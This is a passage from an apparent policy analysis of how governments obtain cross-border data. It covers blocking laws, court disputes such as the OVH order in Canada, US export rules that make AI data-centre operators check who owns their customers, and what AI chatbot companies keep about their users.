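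Member states could ask one another to preserve data quickly, search for and hand over stored data, and help collect traffic data as it is created. They could also ask for live interception of content if the receiving state's law allows it. These powers would extend beyond hacking to electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The convention would also require each member to have a law letting its officials order people on its territory to produce data they possess or control. The law would have to let officials order any provider that offers services in the country to produce subscriber information. The convention thus leaves the reach of these orders to national law and courts, and it doesn't lift the American ban on giving content to foreign governments.

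Human rights groups and technology companies object that each state decides which crimes carry four years in prison. Some governments impose such sentences for criticising officials or for same-sex relationships, and could use the convention to seek evidence about dissidents who have fled abroad. Supporters reply that the convention requires respect for human rights and lets a state refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, sex or ethnic origin.

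That reply is convincing if the request goes to a state with independent courts and officials willing to refuse. The convention gives little protection when both governments want to punish the same kind of speech, because it permits a refusal on these grounds but does not require one. A dissident's chatbot account could then be exposed through a local provider, or through a foreign company with staff in either country.

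## Laws that forbid companies to comply

A blocking law forbids a company to hand data to a foreign government except through approved channels, such as a treaty request. The United States has one that bans companies from giving content to foreign police, and France, China and the European Union have others. A company that receives a foreign order for records covered by such a law may have to break either the law or the order. Courts usually enforce their own country's order anyway, though the dispute can delay disclosure for years.

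### What each law covers

| Law | Records covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | Content held by companies that offer messaging, storage or processing to the public | Damages payable to the customer |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 48 | Personal data | €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Data Act, Article 32 | Non-personal data that cloud companies hold in the EU | Set by each member state |
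| French statute of 1968 | Economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information | Six months in prison and fines of up to €90,000 |
| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | Any data stored in mainland China | 5 million yuan (about $740,000) and loss of the business licence |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Personal information stored in mainland China | 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover |

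The American ban applies even when foreign police are investigating a crime committed in their country by one of its citizens and a court there has ordered disclosure. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, a provider that breaks the ban risks a civil lawsuit. The ban does not cover account records.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. But the article does not rule out the regulation's other grounds for sending data abroad, which include important public interests that EU or national law recognises. The European Commission pointed this out to the US Supreme Court in the Microsoft Ireland case. A company that receives an American warrant can therefore look for another legal ground instead of refusing outright.

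Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has covered non-personal data such as a corporate customer's name and the number of chips it rents. Article 32 requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from getting such data if disclosure would conflict with EU or national law, for instance the law on trade secrets. Where no international agreement applies, a company may still comply with an order that creates such a conflict if the foreign legal system requires orders to be specific, reasoned and proportionate. A court there must also be able to review the company's objection and consider the interests that EU law protects. An American warrant for one suspect's files might well meet these conditions, but a subpoena for a whole customer list, with no link to any suspect, probably would not.

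France's statute has two main prohibitions. One covers information whose disclosure could harm French sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. The other covers business and technical information sought as evidence for foreign proceedings, unless the request comes through a treaty. A list of who rents computing power could fall under both.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law is broader still. It forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval, as Zhou, Li and Chen (2021) explain in *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?* The final text dropped a phrase about foreign requests, so the ban also covers data that a company volunteers. The ban applies wherever the data was created. If a Chinese cloud company keeps its Lagos subsidiary's customer list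 only in Hangzhou, it needs the Chinese government's approval to give the list to Nigerian police, even for a crime committed in Lagos.

Records collected and stored outside China generally fall outside Article 36. Zhou and colleagues, who advise multinational companies, report that some clients' first thought was to move their servers abroad. Other Chinese rules require certain data to stay in the country, so this is not always possible.

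### How American courts weigh foreign law

When a company tells an American judge that foreign law forbids disclosure, the judge weighs the two states' interests under the doctrine of comity. The Supreme Court set out the approach in *Aérospatiale* (1987), a lawsuit over a plane crash in Iowa. Two French state-owned aircraft makers argued that the 1968 statute barred them from giving evidence outside the channels of an international convention. The Court held that the convention was optional and that a blocking law does not take away an American court's power to order disclosure. It listed five factors for judges to consider:

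- how important the records are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- how far refusing would harm American interests, and how far complying would harm those of the state where the records are

Many courts also consider the hardship that compliance would cause the company and whether it has acted in good faith.

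In December 2017, American prosecutors subpoenaed three Chinese banks for records on a Hong Kong company suspected of helping North Korea evade sanctions. Two of the banks had branches in the United States. The third had only correspondent accounts there, so prosecutors subpoenaed its records under the USA PATRIOT Act. The banks replied that Chinese law forbade them to send the records directly, and that prosecutors should instead use the legal assistance agreement between the two countries. China's justice ministry supported them.

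Judge Beryl Howell, in Washington, accepted that the conflict with Chinese law was real. The records had originated abroad, which favoured the banks. But the records mattered to an investigation into the financing of North Korea's weapons, and China had a poor history of answering treaty requests for bank records. Howell also doubted that China would punish the banks severely. She ordered disclosure in March 2019 and held the banks in contempt in April, with fines of $50,000 a day. An appeals court upheld her decisions that July.

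American courts usually order companies to hand over records even when foreign law forbids it, particularly when the government wants them for a serious criminal case. Private parties have a weaker claim. In 2011, a federal court in New York told the jeweller Tiffany to use the Hague Evidence Convention to get Chinese banks' records on alleged counterfeiters. The CLOUD Act's motion to quash would not have helped the banks, because China has no executive agreement with the United States.

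The judge who weighs the two states' interests sits in one of them, and may count it against the company if the other state rarely enforces its law. In 2007, France's highest court upheld a lawyer's conviction and €10,000 fine under the 1968 statute for seeking information for American litigation. American judges have often taken the rarity of such convictions as a sign that companies risk little by complying with American demands.

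### The Canadian order to OVH

Canada's dispute with OVH raises the same conflict, though no American company is involved. On 19 April 2024, the Ontario Court of Justice ordered OVH's French parent and its Canadian subsidiary to give the Royal Canadian Mounted Police records linked to four network addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The police wanted subscriber information and metadata, but not content, for a national security investigation, according to *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), an account by a Canadian lawyer who helps companies respond to police demands.

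The Canadian subsidiary said it had no access to the parent's customer records. The parent said that it did not operate in Canada and that French law prohibited disclosure. Citing court documents, heise online's *Canadian Court* reports that the French economy ministry's unit overseeing the 1968 statute warned in letters of May 2024 and January 2025 that sending the data directly to the Canadian police would be illegal. OVH had already preserved the data, and the French justice ministry promised to speed up a formal request, but the Canadian authorities insisted on direct disclosure.

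Judge Heather Perkins-McVey ruled against both companies on 25 September 2025. She found that the subsidiary was connected enough to the records to have "possession or control" of them, partly because it had previously given police information about an address hosted in Germany. She also found that the parent's "virtual presence" brought it under Canadian jurisdiction, because OVH had data centres in Canada and its website described a single global business. She accepted that the French statute applied but saw no real risk of prosecution, because France rarely enforces it. She held that the police could choose between a treaty request and a production order, and that national security outweighed comity.

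The judge relied for the idea of virtual presence on *Brecknell*, a 2018 British Columbia ruling that allowed an order against the American website Craigslist. *What digital sovereignty?* objects that Craigslist had already promised to comply with such an order, whereas OVH's parent rejected Canadian jurisdiction from the start. It also argues that the subsidiary's earlier help proved only that the parent had been willing to cooperate. If courts treat such help as evidence of control, subsidiaries will have good reason to stop helping.

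The criticism about control is persuasive, because a subsidiary normally cannot give its parent orders. The criticism about jurisdiction is less persuasive, because OVH sells to Canadians and its group runs data centres there. Canadian law on this point is unsettled. According to McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police*, a Quebec court had earlier approved an order for Snapchat data that was stored in California and could not be opened from Canada. Yet after the OVH ruling, Michael Geist (2026), a law professor in Ottawa, wrote that Canadian production orders have "no extraterritorial force".

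The weakest part of the ruling is its treatment of the treaty. In the Chinese banks case, prosecutors had reason to think a request to Beijing would fail, but France had promised to act quickly on data that OVH had already set aside. Under the American factors, that alternative would have counted strongly in OVH's favour.

OVH asked Ontario's Superior Court to review the decision and suspend it before the 27 October 2025 deadline. On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged the parent and the subsidiary with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice. Both companies intend to contest the charges. Canadian law punishes a failure to comply only when it is "without lawful excuse", so the trial court may have to decide whether a French prohibition is a lawful excuse.

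Disobeying the Canadian order carries a fine of up to C$250,000, more than the maximum under the French law. Based on the fines alone, OVHcloud would do better to obey Canada. But it tells customers that the law of the country where their data is stored will govern it, and European providers use such promises to win business from American rivals. More than two years passed between the order and the charges, although French officials had said they could process a treaty request within weeks.

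### European rulings on transfers to the United States

EU law also restricts the routine transfer of personal data to countries whose governments can get it too easily. In *Schrems II* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, which let companies send personal data to the United States. The court objected that Section 702 and other surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge them before an independent tribunal. Companies could still use standard contract clauses, but they had to check whether American law would undermine the clauses' protections.

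The United States responded with a 2022 executive order that requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate. The order also created the Data Protection Review Court, a body within the executive branch, to rule on foreigners' complaints. On that basis, the European Commission approved a new arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the approval. He argued that the review body was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The court rejected both arguments in September 2025. It found that the rules on appointing and dismissing the body's judges protected their independence, and that review after collection was enough. The court assessed the situation as it stood in 2023, before President Trump removed the Democratic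 members of the board that oversees part of the system. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice.

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework lets a European subsidiary send customer records to a certified American parent for ordinary business purposes. American officials can then order the parent to hand over the records it holds. If the Court of Justice struck the framework down, more of those records might stay in Europe, but an American order would still cover any records there that the parent controlled.

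### What blocking laws achieve

The American ban on disclosing content has been the most effective of these laws, mainly because the largest providers are American and have more to fear from courts and customers at home than from most foreign police forces. Britain spent years negotiating an exception. It has used the exception mainly for live interception, which a separate American law, the Wiretap Act, had blocked.

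The ban also gave Washington leverage in negotiations with other governments. To get an executive agreement, a foreign government must accept the CLOUD Act's conditions and, as the Cross-Border Data Forum notes, remove its own restrictions on companies answering American orders. France's statute and Article 48 could give the EU similar leverage in its talks with Washington, even if they seldom stop an order in court.

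European law has not stopped companies such as Microsoft from giving content stored in Europe to American police. Those disclosures may have been legal, because the GDPR has exceptions. But a fine of 4 percent of worldwide turnover is a weak deterrent if companies expect to find an exception, or if regulators are reluctant to punish a company for obeying an ally's court. Stricter enforcement would make foreign judges take the law more seriously, but it would penalize companies for a dispute they did not start.

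For more than a decade, China's restrictions kept American regulators from fully inspecting the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York. The penalty for refusing was at first a fine on an accounting firm. Beijing agreed to inspections in August 2022, after Congress threatened to remove the companies from American stock exchanges.

A blocking law also depends on the company to invoke it, since a secrecy order can keep the customer and the other government from learning of the demand. The EU has therefore begun to look at who controls the provider as well as what the provider discloses. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would bar companies from some sensitive public work if their home state could force disclosures that conflict with EU law, according to *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (Geist, 2026).

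The Stored Communications Act does not stop a US cloud company from voluntarily giving Chinese police a compute customer's name and payment details, but a Chinese company would need the Chinese government's permission to give the FBI the same details from a server in Hangzhou.

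## How rules on AI chips create registries of computing customers

A customer can rent a processor with little more than an email address and a working bank card, and for most of the cloud industry's history, providers had no legal reason to find out who owned their customers. Since November 2026, American export controls have required companies that run large data centres with advanced AI chips to work out which customers belong to Chinese groups, even if the data centre is in Lagos and its operator has no American parent. Governments can demand the resulting records as they can any other account records.

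### The proposal to check customers

Banks must verify who their clients are and report suspicious ones to the government. In October 2023, AI policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. Their paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommends that the US government set a threshold of computing power and update it as the technology changes. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones, with little effect on customers with smaller projects.

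The argument starts from a weakness of export bans, which is that a seller loses control of a chip once it ships. A provider that rents out chips keeps them, knows how many each customer is using, and can cut a customer off at any time. Officials could let a foreign university rent a hundred chips but refuse it ten thousand. They would also get some warning if an unknown organisation began training a very large model.

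*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a role for cloud providers in keeping records, checking what AI developers report and enforcing rules on those developers. It argues that much of this could rely on billing and hardware-usage data that providers already collect, so they wouldn't need to read what customers store or run.

In 2009, and again in 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security took the position that renting out computing capacity is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent time on one in another country. Egan and Heim wanted to close this gap. They called for other countries to join the scheme because, if only the United States checked customers, the company could have gone to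 a provider elsewhere.

### The American proposal of January 2024

By then the US government was already working on customer checks, originally for a different purpose. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, launching attacks from them and moving on before investigators could identify them. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI extended the effort to foreigners who rent American machines to train powerful models. The bureau's January 2024 proposal combined the two.

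Every American cloud provider would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers, including small ones, and collecting their contact details, payment details and network addresses. For a corporate customer, the provider would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the company or exercised substantial control over it. The provider would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, and certify its checks to the Commerce Department every year.

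Many foreign customers buy American cloud services from local resellers, so the provider may never learn their names. The proposal would have let a provider use a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran equivalent checks. The provider would have had ten days to supply the reseller's written programme if the department asked for it, and 30 days to drop a reseller that did not comply.

Companies would have kept most of the identity files themselves, but they would have routinely reported large training runs to the government. A provider would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer that was training a large model that could be used for hacking. The report would have covered the customer's identity and means of payment, the estimated number of operations, the start and finish dates, and the customer's security practices. Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations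 in total, on a cluster able to perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second.

The Biden administration left office a year later without finalising the proposal. Trump revoked the AI order on his first day back, which removed the basis for the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the identity checks still had a legal basis, but they were not binding because the rule was still only a proposal.

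In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled chips, including through cloud services, as it regulates shipments. The bill does not itself require providers to keep customer files. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that when the department acted in November, it relied on the existing Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A provider might cite the House bill as evidence that the 2018 Act does not cover cloud services. The department could answer that its new rule requires a licence for the chip, not for the service.

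### The rule of November 2026

The new provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to ship an advanced AI chip if it knows that a data centre will use the chip to give certain customers a "significant volume" of computing power. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong.

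The rule applies to the affected data centres "wherever located", although Johnson describes them as being in embargoed countries. The test is based on the customer's corporate family. A Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen counts as Chinese, but an American company's Beijing office does not, since its ultimate parent is in the United States.

The rule applies to foreign operators because American jurisdiction here depends on the chip. Export regulations normally don't cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this exception doesn't apply when a party knows of a prohibited use. A separate rule already covers many advanced chips made abroad with American technology. A Nigerian operator with Nigerian shareholders and a server built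 in Taiwan may therefore need the US government's permission before it takes on a large Chinese customer.

The bureau decides applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

### How much computing power needs a licence

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives:

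1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is 95 servers of the usual eight-chip design. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, reaches the threshold with roughly 333 chips.

A cluster of this size is useful but far from the largest. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP. The same training would take about five months on 760 chips. Running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, the cluster would need more than ten years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Biden's order.

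The licence rule covers much smaller projects than a scheme limited to frontier training would. Otherwise, a company could avoid scrutiny by splitting its work among several medium-sized data centres. But the wider coverage also means operators must investigate many customers who could not train a leading model with the computing power they rent.

The rule still covers some computing power that is split between sites, because it adds together "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator has sites in Lagos and Accra, and Chinese-owned customers rent 400 H100s at each. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, the total is about 12.7 million and the rule applies. Morrison Foerster suggests that such operators consider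 separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest.

How the rule treats several unrelated Chinese customers is less clear. The bureau's summary refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". If each customer has its own allowance, an operator can ignore the small ones, but if their use counts together, a customer with 20 chips could take the data centre over the limit. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies raise this question in their comments, which the bureau will accept until 19 January 2027. Until the bureau clarifies this, a cautious operator will add the customers' use together and check all of them.

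The operator also has to keep checking its customers after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts providing significant computing power to covered companies, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it was not a party to the original sale. An existing customer can become a covered company through a change of ownership. If a Chinese group bought a Kenyan company that rents 800 H100s in Lagos, the operator could need a licence even if it had not installed or reassigned any machines.

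Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". An application sent that week would probably be too late, because the licence itself must be obtained by the deadline. The threat is serious because data centres need new chips every few years.

### Why operators must know who owns their customers

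In form, the rule is a licence requirement, though some news accounts described it as a duty to identify end users. The bureau's summary contains no list of fields like the one in the 2024 proposal and describes no standing duty to send customer lists to Washington. But the bureau says data centres, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the embargoed countries.

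This inquiry is wider than the test for a licence. A company with its headquarters and parent in Nairobi does not need a licence merely because a Chinese investor owns 15 percent of it. But the operator still has to find out about the investor to judge who controls the company, and will probably keep the information.

An operator that asks its customers no questions can still be liable. The export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. A civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, which for 760 H100s would be tens of millions of dollars. The operator's best defence is a dated record of its questions and the customer's answers.

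Resellers add to the customer records an operator keeps. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so an operator that rents 2,000 chips to a Singapore reseller needs to know who uses them. It can ask the reseller for names or rely on the reseller's promise to serve no covered company above the limit. Relying on the promise reveals less about customers but gives the operator little protection if it has reason to doubt the promise.

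US officials have in mind the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company they suspect of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Johnson reports that Megaspeed's deals for the chips came to $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nobody has proved this in court, but the case shows why an address in Singapore and a valid method of payment would not satisfy the bureau.

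To use the exemption for recommender systems, an operator needs information about a customer's work as well as its ownership. The operator must have some basis for believing that a Chinese retailer, for example, is using the chips to rank products and not to train a general-purpose model. A signed statement from the customer might be enough at first. If the pattern of use looked wrong, the operator would have to ask for more, and its records could then include details of the customer's software and business plans.

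The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if certain reports are filed. Stan says the reports are monthly, and Morrison Foerster says whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file them. The condition applies to the supply of chips to these five countries and does not require a monthly report on every cloud customer.

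### Customer checks inside China

A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China also creates a customer file. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications to sell certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. Under the version in the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers for use in the United States. The Chinese recipient must also check who uses the chips remotely.

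Pillsbury, a law firm, says the end-user requirements include customer checks by the recipient and physical security for the chips. It says a laboratory in the United States must also test a sample of the chips, and no company headquartered in China or another embargoed country may control that laboratory. American officials can therefore verify the hardware at home, but they have to rely much more on the Chinese buyer for information about who logs in.

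The buyer's file is stored in China, where Chinese officers can demand it under the security laws described earlier. If an American export official asks for the same file as part of an investigation, the Data Security Law probably bars the buyer from handing it over without Beijing's approval. The condition may therefore let the Chinese government know more than the American government about who uses these chips. An exporter could try to reduce the problem by requiring regular reports in the sales contract, but the buyer might need approval for those too.

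| | January 2024 proposal | January 2026 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks customers | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Chinese recipients of the chips | Data-centre operators and chip exporters in any country |
| Purpose of the check | To identify every foreign customer and its main owners | To keep unauthorised users off the chips | To find customers with owners or a parent in China, Macau or an embargoed country |
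| What the US government would receive without a separate demand | Yearly certifications and reports on large training runs | Information about the checks, through licensing | Licence applications |
| Status | Not finalised by the Biden administration | In force | In force since 19 November 2026 |

### How the file reaches a government

An operator that wants to keep a large Chinese customer has to disclose it in a licence application, which must identify the parties to the transaction and explain what the chips are for. The Commerce Department normally shares applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which can recommend refusal. All four departments may therefore learn the customer's name without issuing a subpoena.

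Applying may also be risky for the operator. Morrison Foerster says the November rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. If the bureau thinks some of those arrangements already needed a licence, an operator that applies before the February deadline could be supplying evidence against itself. An operator that does not apply risks losing its supply of chips.

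Chip sellers can become another source of customer records. Nvidia or a server manufacturer cannot ship to Lagos if it knows that the chips will serve a covered company above the threshold, so it has good reason to ask the operator about its customers. The answer might be a one-line assurance or a spreadsheet with names, owners and chip counts. If a California seller keeps such a spreadsheet, American officials can get it from the seller without approaching the Nigerian operator.

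Part 762 of the export regulations also requires companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years and to let officials of the bureau and other US agencies inspect and copy them on request. The duty to allow inspection and copying applies to record keepers both inside and outside the United States. Once an agency has asked for a record, the company may not destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the five years are over.

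An American inspector would still need Nigeria's consent to search an office in Lagos, but the bureau can make it harder for the company to buy American products if the inspection is refused. It keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies whose honesty it could not confirm, and sellers must take extra steps before supplying them. It can also move a company to the Entity List, which generally means sellers need a licence to supply it with any American product. An operator whose business depends on the next shipment may open its files voluntarily, even if its lawyers think the bureau lacks jurisdiction.

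Public cloud providers in the United States have a legal argument for refusing informal inspections. The Stored Communications Act bars them from giving customer records to an American government body unless an exception applies, and an informal request is not an exception. The provider could insist on a subpoena, which the 2018 Act allows the Commerce Department to issue. As explained earlier, a subpoena covers a customer's identity and payment details but probably not who owns it. However, the customer can waive the protection by consenting, and a provider that expects inspections is likely to write consent into its contracts. Chip sellers and landlords usually cannot use this argument because the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover them.

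Nigerian police or regulators can also order a local operator to produce the file under Nigerian law. The United States has given host states such as Nigeria a reason to want these files. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export-control system. A government that fears those measures could require every data centre in the country to register its customers. American law would not limit how that government used the register, so it could look up which opposition groups or foreign embassies rent machines.

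If the operator belongs to a larger group, the home state can also demand the file through the parent company. The ownership checks make such demands more useful, because the checks combine information that was previously scattered among the sales team, the billing system and the customer's own company filings.

### The security case and the risk of other uses

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). If the United States has good reason to refuse a company 5,000 chips, it makes little sense to let the company use the same chips over a network. But nobody can apply a limit on remote use without knowing who the users are.

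That argument supports checks on large customers with hidden owners, but it is a much weaker reason to keep a permanent file on every customer or to allow access to the file for purposes unrelated to export control. A Ghanaian hospital that rents 30 chips to analyse scans poses almost none of the risk that Moolenaar describes, but an operator unsure how to count small customers may investigate it anyway.

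Governments also tend to find new uses for identity records. The American cloud proposal began in 2021 as a way to trace hackers and within three years had become a way to monitor AI training. The uses of bank records grew in a similar way. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required records that would be useful in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 added counterterrorism intelligence to those purposes. In 2023 American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity. Many concerned real crimes, but a bank also has reason to report a doubtful customer to protect itself, and a cloud operator at risk of an export fine would have the same incentive.

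More than one part of the US government already has an interest in computing customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. The Treasury enforces financial sanctions, and the council coordinates security policy across the intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Their involvement makes it harder to assume that customer information would stay with a few licensing officers, though it does not prove that either body plans to search customer files.

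Governments could also misuse these records for commercial advantage. A record of how many chips a company rents, and when that number rose, can reveal a model launch months in advance. Trade negotiators could use such records to learn how dependent a country is on American computing power. Officials could favour a domestic company if they knew that its foreign rival was about to run short of chips.

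American law limits publication more than official use. The 2018 Act bars public disclosure of information from licence applications and enforcement work unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. Federal officials who leak trade secrets can also go to prison. But the Act lets agencies share this information for export enforcement, and congressional committees can obtain it. These provisions give a customer in Accra no right to know that an application named it, or to correct a mistaken finding that it belongs to a Chinese group.

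Retention rules mostly set minimum periods. The 2024 proposal would have required companies to keep records for at least two years after an account closed, and Part 762 requires five years, but neither requires companies to delete the records afterwards. European data protection law does require companies to delete personal data they no longer need, which helps individuals whose passports or home addresses are on file. It does little for corporate customers, because their names and chip counts are not personal data.

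A narrower arrangement could follow Egan and Heim's original design. Providers would check only customers above a clear threshold and keep the records themselves, and officials would receive reports on high-risk customers instead of a general list. A legislature could also ban the use of the reports for tax, immigration or trade policy, set a deletion date, and require notice to the customer once an inquiry ended. American officials could still license or refuse a large Chinese project, but they could learn less about the data center's other customers.

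An operator can adopt part of that design without a new law. After verifying a small customer, it could record the result and the date, return the passport copies and shareholder lists, and give the chip seller an assurance instead of names. But Part 762 may require it to keep some of those papers, and if a customer later proves to have a hidden Chinese parent company, the operator will want to show officials exactly what it saw. The threat of a fine therefore gives companies a reason to keep more than the rule may require.

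## What AI companies hold about their users, and who can order it

A company that rents out chips knows who its customers are and how much computing they use. A chatbot company usually knows this about its users too, and it also holds what they wrote. US officials probably need a warrant for a foreign user's prompts, but a subpoena is enough for the user's name and card number. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese service, stores both account details and prompts in China.

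### What the services keep, and for how long

To open an account with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, a person gives the company a name, email address and phone number, plus payment details for a paid plan. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also lists data that the user's device sends automatically, including device type, network address and times of use. The user's prompts and files, and Claude's replies, add to this data. Some chatbots also keep a "memory", a set of notes from earlier conversations.

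Identity checks are adding to these files. Since July 2026, Anthropic has warned consumers in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that it may ask them to confirm their age or identity. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, this can involve collecting a picture of a government identity document, a photo or video of the user, and a template of the user's face. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Persona, a San Francisco company, runs the checks. American investigators could therefore send a subpoena to Persona instead of Anthropic. Persona may be neither a communications company nor a seller of storage, in which case the limits in the Stored Communications Act would not apply to it.

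In September 2025 Anthropic said it would refuse companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it does not serve, such as China. To enforce that rule, it has to find out who owns its business customers.

How long a chat survives depends on the service and on whether anyone has flagged it:

| Service | Normal retention | Longer retention |
|---|---|---|
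| OpenAI's interface for software developers | Up to 30 days for abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and replies; some files and conversations until the customer deletes them | As long as the law requires, or as OpenAI needs to protect its services or prevent harm |
| Claude's consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training; up to 2 years for chats flagged as breaking the rules, and 7 years for their safety scores |
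| Google's Gemini app, under its 2025 terms | 18 months by default, or 72 hours if the user turned off saved activity | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers had seen |

The exceptions for safety matter most to investigators, because police are likely to want flagged chats. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, automated systems do the flagging, so a novelist's murder scene could be flagged by mistake and kept for two years. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 of those bans on appeal, but it does not report how many of the banned accounts had flagged chats.

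Large customers used to be able to avoid the problem by negotiating "zero data retention", under which the company deletes prompts and replies once it has answered. But since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, even for these customers, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Its reason is that software can detect some attacks, such as a spying campaign spread over hundreds of small requests, only by examining the requests together. This is a reasonable safety measure, but it also creates a month of records that officials can demand. If the customer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays there, so investigators have a second company they can approach.

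### How a court can keep what a user deletes

A lawsuit can suspend all these deletion periods. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train models. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted". MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) explains that she wanted to learn whether users who had obtained copyrighted text were especially likely to delete their chats. The order covered chats users had marked as temporary, and the output of paying business customers that OpenAI normally deleted after 30 days, according to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* (2025).

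OpenAI objected that compliance would be a heavy engineering burden and would conflict with European data protection law. Dataconomy reports that Judge Sidney Stein rejected both arguments and noted that OpenAI's own terms allowed it to keep data for legal reasons. For more than four months, OpenAI's servers kept the chats that users around the world deleted from their accounts.

The two sides then agreed to end the duty as of 26 September 2025, and the court approved their agreement in October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside. MLex notes an exception for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. A chat deleted in Accra in June 2025 could therefore be kept longer than one deleted in Paris on the same day. OpenAI said that October, in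 *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), that the newspaper was still demanding that the company keep a set of user data from April to September.

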